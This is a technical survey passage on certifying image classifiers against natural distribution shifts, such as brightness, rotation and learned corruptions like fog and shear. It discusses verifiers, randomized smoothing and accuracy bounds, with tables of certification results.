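Training a network to resist small perturbations may not make it more reliable in fog or snow. Kalita and Singh summarise earlier work as finding that accuracy on shifted images often rises linearly with accuracy on clean ones. If so, certified networks start at a disadvantage, because they are less accurate on clean images. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) found that the best certified networks on CIFAR-10 trailed an ordinary one on clean images by 12 percentage points for perturbations of 2/255 per pixel and by 37 for 8/255.

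Despite this, Mao and colleagues think certified training could help with shifts. On MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits, it improved accuracy for every corruption except brightness. Certified MNIST networks lose about a percentage point or less of accuracy on clean images, so even a small gain in robustness can outweigh the loss. They report similar results on CIFAR-10-C, which is more surprising because certified training lowers clean accuracy much more on CIFAR-10.

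*Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) tested a defence that denoises each image before an ordinary network classifies it. The table shows that accuracy on CIFAR-10-C depends heavily on the corruption.

| Corruption | Without denoising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 42.4% | 84.7% |
| Blur | 72.7% | 75.5% |
| Weather | 86.2% | 78.0% |
| Digital | 78.8% | 73.4% |
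| Overall | 71.9% | 77.5% |

The defence doubled accuracy under noise but lowered it for weather and digital corruptions. The overall gain comes almost entirely from noise, so a benchmark with more weather and less noise could have shown a loss. Adding a detection step restored accuracy on weather to 84.3%, though accuracy under blur fell to 71.8%. The smoothed classifiers that Sun's group tested had the same weakness. Brightness, the one exception on MNIST-C, is also a low-frequency change.

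Natural shifts can also remove a misleading association that held in the training data. If most training photographs of water birds show water in the background, a network may learn to recognise the water and then fail on a water bird photographed on land. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) builds on a 2022 finding by Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi that training against attacks can increase a network's reliance on such cues.

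The analysis uses a linear classifier with two features. One, like the shape of the bird, always agrees with the label, while the other, like the background, agrees with it only most of the time. An L∞ attack moves both features by the same amount, so it removes a larger share of the weaker one. If the typical values are 2 for shape and 1 for background, an attack of 0.5 removes a quarter of the first and half of the second. Training on the attacked data then tends to increase the classifier's reliance on shape. If the background is the stronger feature, training can increase reliance on the background instead.

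Wang and colleagues found that L∞ perturbations improved accuracy on shifted data when the misleading association was moderate. L∞ perturbations also helped when the association was strong, if the reliable feature was easier to learn than the background. When the association was strong and the background was easier to learn, both L∞ and L2 perturbations could reduce accuracy. Experiments on artificial data matched the theory. In real photographs, it is hard to measure how easily each feature is learned, so an operator cannot yet use the theory to predict whether the perturbations will raise or lower a given network's accuracy.

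Measured stability is not a good guide either. Kalita and Singh compared 13 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that clean accuracy predicted their ranking on corrupted images almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.99). Consistency under the six mild operations added almost nothing once they accounted for clean accuracy. The correlation between consistency and how much better a network did on corrupted images than its clean accuracy suggested was 0.79 across all 13 networks, but it fell to 0.19 when they removed one poorly trained network and refitted the trend line.

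Gupta and Passerone (2025), in *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*, list robustness to distribution shift, to noisy or distorted inputs, and to attacks as separate requirements. For an operator choosing between two certified networks, the most useful extra test is to measure each network's accuracy and coverage on labelled images from the conditions the system will meet.

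## Certifying against realistic image changes

Tilting the camera or brightening the light changes nearly every pixel, often by far more than the usual certified distances. To cover such a change, researchers can certify a classifier over the set of images the change can produce, instead of over a ball around the original image. A formula defines this set for brightness or rotation. Fog has no simple formula, so researchers train a generative model to imitate it.

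### Changes with few parameters

A brightness change adds one number b to every pixel value. Only b varies, so the possible images form a line segment, whereas an L∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image lets 3,072 values vary independently. Along this segment, the scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. The lowest margin is therefore at an end of the segment or at a point where a score changes slope, and a program can check all of these points.

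Contrast works the same way, because each pixel value is proportional to the contrast factor. Fading from a sharp image to a blurred copy does too. Varying the width of the blur is harder, because the weights of the neighbouring pixels do not change in proportion to the width.

A formula with only a few parameters can describe a realistic image change such as brightening. A proof can then cover changes that are large in L2 distance, such as raising every CIFAR-10 value by 0.05, because the network has to withstand only this change and not every other change of the same L2 size. VHAGaR's brightness and occlusion thresholds use such formulas and hold for every possible input.

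Randomized smoothing benefits too. Instead of adding separate noise to every pixel value, the system adds one random number to the whole image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two brightness changes simply add up, so the usual proof applies to b alone. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, give the smoothing formula for any acceptance threshold τ. If a class has a share p of the vote, its share stays above τ for every change smaller than

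$$\sigma\,\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(\tau)\big)$$

With σ = 0.2 and p = 90%, the class keeps its majority for brightness changes of up to 0.25 and at least 60% of the vote for changes of up to 0.20. Adding separate noise to every pixel value, with the same σ and p, certifies an L2 distance of 0.256. On CIFAR-10, that covers brightness changes of only 0.0046, about one intensity level in an 8-bit image.

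With σ = 0.2, this method rules out flips from brightness changes smaller than 0.1 when the winning class gets at least Φ(0.5), or 69.2%, of the vote. This confidence threshold holds for every input, apart from the usual sampling error. It assumes that no pixel value hits the limit of 1, because darkening an image can't restore information lost where the camera turned a bright area pure white.

Certifying a network against individual changes does not certify it against their combination. A network might keep its prediction under every permitted brightness change and every permitted rotation but change it when both occur together. Delattre and colleagues similarly prove that, in systems that take an image and a text, the change to each input can stay within its own certified limit while the two changes together go beyond what the proofs cover.

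### Why rotation is harder

To rotate an image, a program takes each pixel of the new image and calculates where that point was in the original. The answer usually falls between pixels, at some position (u, v), so the program mixes the four nearest values. This is called bilinear interpolation:

$$\text{value} = \sum_{k,l} x_{k,l}\,\max(0,\,1-|u-k|)\,\max(0,\,1-|v-l|)$$

For a pixel ten pixels from the centre, a one-degree rotation moves the sampling point (u, v) by 0.17 pixels, so about 17% of the new value comes from a neighbour. At the edge of a white stroke, the pixel's value can therefore change by 0.17, over three times the perturbation limit of 0.05 in VHAGaR's L∞ experiments. A 30-degree rotation moves (u, v) by more than five pixels, and the value may rise and fall several times during the rotation.

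Each pixel still depends on only one parameter, but now through sines, cosines and products that are not smooth everywhere. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) notes that propagating bounds through such image operations often gives loose or uninformative results.

A verifier can instead record the lowest and highest value each pixel takes over the whole range of angles. But these ranges ignore that all the pixels depend on the same angle, so the proof must also cover many images that no rotation produces. The MetaRoom problems in the VNN-COMP competition use such pixel ranges for camera motion. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

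### Proofs for rotated images

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, keep the link between pixels and angle. Their program, Super-DeepG, encloses each pixel value between two straight lines that depend on the angle θ. It finds the lower line in three steps, and the upper one in the same way:

1. It rotates the image by a few sample angles and fits the highest line that stays below the pixel's value at all of them.
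2. It computes a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel's value and the line can change with the angle.
3. It divides the range of angles into small pieces, measures the gap at the middle of each piece, and lowers the line enough to hold everywhere in between.

Suppose the gap can change by at most 0.2 per degree, and the program divides one degree into 250 pieces. Every angle is then within 0.002 degrees of a measured one, so an allowance of 0.0004 is enough. An ordinary verifier takes the lines as input and tries to prove that the class stays the same.

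Dividing rotations into narrower ranges of angles improves certification more than adding samples does. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, Super-DeepG certified 86% of the images when it processed six degrees at a time and 98% when it processed one degree at a time. The network classified 98% of the unrotated images correctly, so no higher figure was possible.

| Dataset | Change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
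|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
| MNIST | Shift up to 1 pixel in each direction | 99% | 98% | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | – | 18% | 3.7 |

Each row covers only the first 100 test images, so the 65% has a standard error of almost five points. An earlier program, DeepG, reached the same 98% on MNIST but took 211 seconds per image, partly because it can't use a graphics card. A faster program based on simple pixel ranges certified at most 23% on the CIFAR-10 network for which Super-DeepG certified 65%, so here too the certified percentage depends on the verifier.

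Each of these certificates applies to a single image, and none gives a confidence threshold. If an image arrives already tilted, the operator can certify all rotations of it, but these may not include the upright original, because interpolation blurs fine detail that rotating back does not restore.

When a real camera moves, new scenery enters at the edge of the picture. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) studies how the image of a flat scene changes when the camera moves, and has to fill the missing pixels artificially. On CIFAR-10, filling them with copies of nearby image content gave better certified results than stark borders, though a real camera would show neither. The paper also tested a network that judges whether a runway is visible, trained without any attempt to make it robust. The verifier certified 16% of the test images for camera shifts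 of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of one degree.

### Learning a change from examples

In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) proposed learning the perturbation set from original images paired with changed versions. They train a conditional variational autoencoder with three networks. The first compresses the difference between the two images into a short list of numbers called a code. The second, the generator G, rebuilds the changed image from the original and the code. The third takes only the original x and predicts the average code μ(x) and its typical spread s(x).

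After training, the perturbation set contains every image that the generator produces from codes near the average:

$$S(x) = \{\,G(x,\; \mu(x) + s(x)\,u) \;:\; \|u\| \le \delta\,\}$$

Wong and Kolter used such sets for training and for randomized smoothing. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) used them with a deterministic verifier. They connected the generator's output to the classifier's input and treated the two as a single network. For a fixed image x, the verifier checked whether every u in the ball led to the correct class.

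Generators usually end with a sigmoid for every pixel value (784 on MNIST and 3,072 on CIFAR-10), but many verifiers handle only functions made of straight-line segments. Wu's group first encloses each sigmoid between two straight lines. If the verifier then finds a flip, it may depend on a point that is not on the curve, such as a sigmoid value of 0.7 at input 0, where the true value is 0.5. In that case the method adds a bound with one bend, which passes through the correct point and excludes the false one, and runs the verifier again. In one MNIST setting, this raised the average size δ that the verifier could prove from 0.139 to 0.157, while the time per proof rose from 8 to 84 seconds.

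The table shows how many of 100 correctly classified test images the method certified, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The classifiers had ordinary training.

| Dataset | Learned change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
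| MNIST | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

Shear, which slants a digit sideways, causes the steepest fall in the number of certified images, from 76 at size 0.1 to 4 at size 0.2. The other 96 do not all change label, because the count also leaves out images on which the verifier ran out of time. Still, changes that move parts of the image are harder to certify than changes in brightness or contrast, as they are when certifying with formulas.

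The size of a change, δ, has no everyday unit. A δ of 0.1 means a tenth of the spread that the model predicts for that image. It cannot be read as an angle, and 0.1 for fog is not comparable with 0.1 for blur. This makes it hard to tell whether the 84 foggy images withstand light fog or only slight variations of one particular fog.

Training a classifier on the expected change helps certification. On sheared MNIST digits at δ = 0.1, the verifier certified 62.4% of the images for the ordinary classifier and 86.6% for one trained on a generator's sheared digits. Accuracy on generated images predicted the certified share poorly. Two other training methods had similar accuracy (78.7% and 79.5%), but the verifier certified 37.0% of the images for the first and 73.8% for the second.

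### What the generator leaves out

The proof covers the generator's images, and real fog may look different, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest having people inspect each flip the verifier finds, since it may reveal a weakness in the classifier or just an unrealistic image. A successful proof produces no flips to inspect, so nothing alerts the developer to the kinds of fog the generator cannot make.

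Wong and Kolter therefore measure how closely the set approaches real changed images by searching the ball for the code that best reproduces each one. For a set of common CIFAR-10 corruptions, the remaining error was 0.005. If this is the mean squared difference per pixel value, which they give as an example of a suitable measure, the nearest generated image is at an L2 distance of about 3.9 from the real one. That is almost 28 times 36/255, and the proof does not rule out a change of prediction within that distance. In principle, a Lipschitz network with L = 1 could extend the guarantee to the real image if the margin were above 5.5 on every generated image, but the usual threshold, for a radius of 36/255, is only 0.20.

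They also prove that a well-trained generator can closely match a real changed image, provided the ball is large enough to contain most of the codes. The balls in the verification experiments are much smaller. The shear networks in VNN-COMP take 792 inputs, of which 784 are pixels, so the code apparently has eight numbers. A ball that contains 95% of these codes has a radius of about 3.9. The largest radius δ in the table is 0.5, and a ball of that size contains fewer than one code in 2,000. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a typical sheared digit to lie inside a certified set. The set may not even contain the original image, because it is centred on the average change.

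These certificates also apply to only one image at a time. A confidence threshold would require a proof in which both the image and the code vary, and the generator would also have to produce sensible outputs for inputs that look like noise.

VNN-COMP included the shear problem, proposed by the team behind the verifier Marabou, as a benchmark in its regular track in 2025 and 2026. Each problem consists of a joined generator and MNIST classifier, a fixed digit and a ball of codes. The verifier must either prove that the classifier is correct for every code in the ball or find one for which it is wrong. The networks have 342,000 to 855,000 weights. Ladner and colleagues explain that the benchmark is meant to test verifiers on something other than hand-made perturbations. A high score shows that a program can handle sigmoids and joined networks, but the competition does not test whether the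 generated digits resemble real slanted handwriting.

### Average accuracy after a shift

An operator may care more about the system's overall accuracy with a new camera than about each image. One can bound that accuracy for every source of images within a stated distance of the test images. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance W, the smallest average distance one must move the test images to turn them into the new ones. Here each image must also keep its label.

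A published certified accuracy is enough to derive such a bound. Let CA(r) be the certified accuracy at radius r. If the images move by W on average, at most a share W/r of them can move further than r. Every other image keeps its correct class if it had a certificate at r. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy on the new images} \;\ge\; \text{CA}(r) - \frac{W}{r}$$

The best CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at r = 36/255, or 0.141. If the new images differ from the old ones by an average of 0.01, at most 7.1% move further than r, so accuracy is at least 74.6%, apart from the sampling error in the 81.7%. This bound still applies when every image changes slightly, a case in which the total-variation theorem gives no guarantee.

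The guarantee covers only small changes, however. With LipNeXt's results at 36/255 and 108/255, the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero when W is about 0.24. Random noise of about one intensity level per pixel value moves a CIFAR-10 image that far.

Measuring the shift in degrees gives a more useful result. Super-DeepG certified 98% of its 100 MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30 degrees. If a camera's tilt averages 3 degrees, at most one image in ten can be tilted by more than 30 degrees, so accuracy is at least 88%. If an operator has measured the tilt and found that only 1% of images exceed 30 degrees, the bound rises to 97%. Both bounds assume that a computed rotation looks like a real tilt and that the test images are typical.

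The bound is an average, so it provides no confidence threshold.

The main difficulty is estimating W. Even two sets of photographs from the same camera appear far apart, because hardly any photograph has a near-duplicate in the other set. Adding photographs reduces the error slowly. If images vary in 20 independent ways, halving the error takes about a million times as many photographs. Unlabelled images also cannot show whether the labels have stayed the same. The bound fails if class frequencies change, because moving a picture labelled "cat" does not change its label to "dog".

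An operator with enough labelled images from the new camera could measure the accuracy directly. The bound is more useful before any such images exist, if something physical limits the change, such as a bracket that keeps the camera from tilting more than a few degrees.
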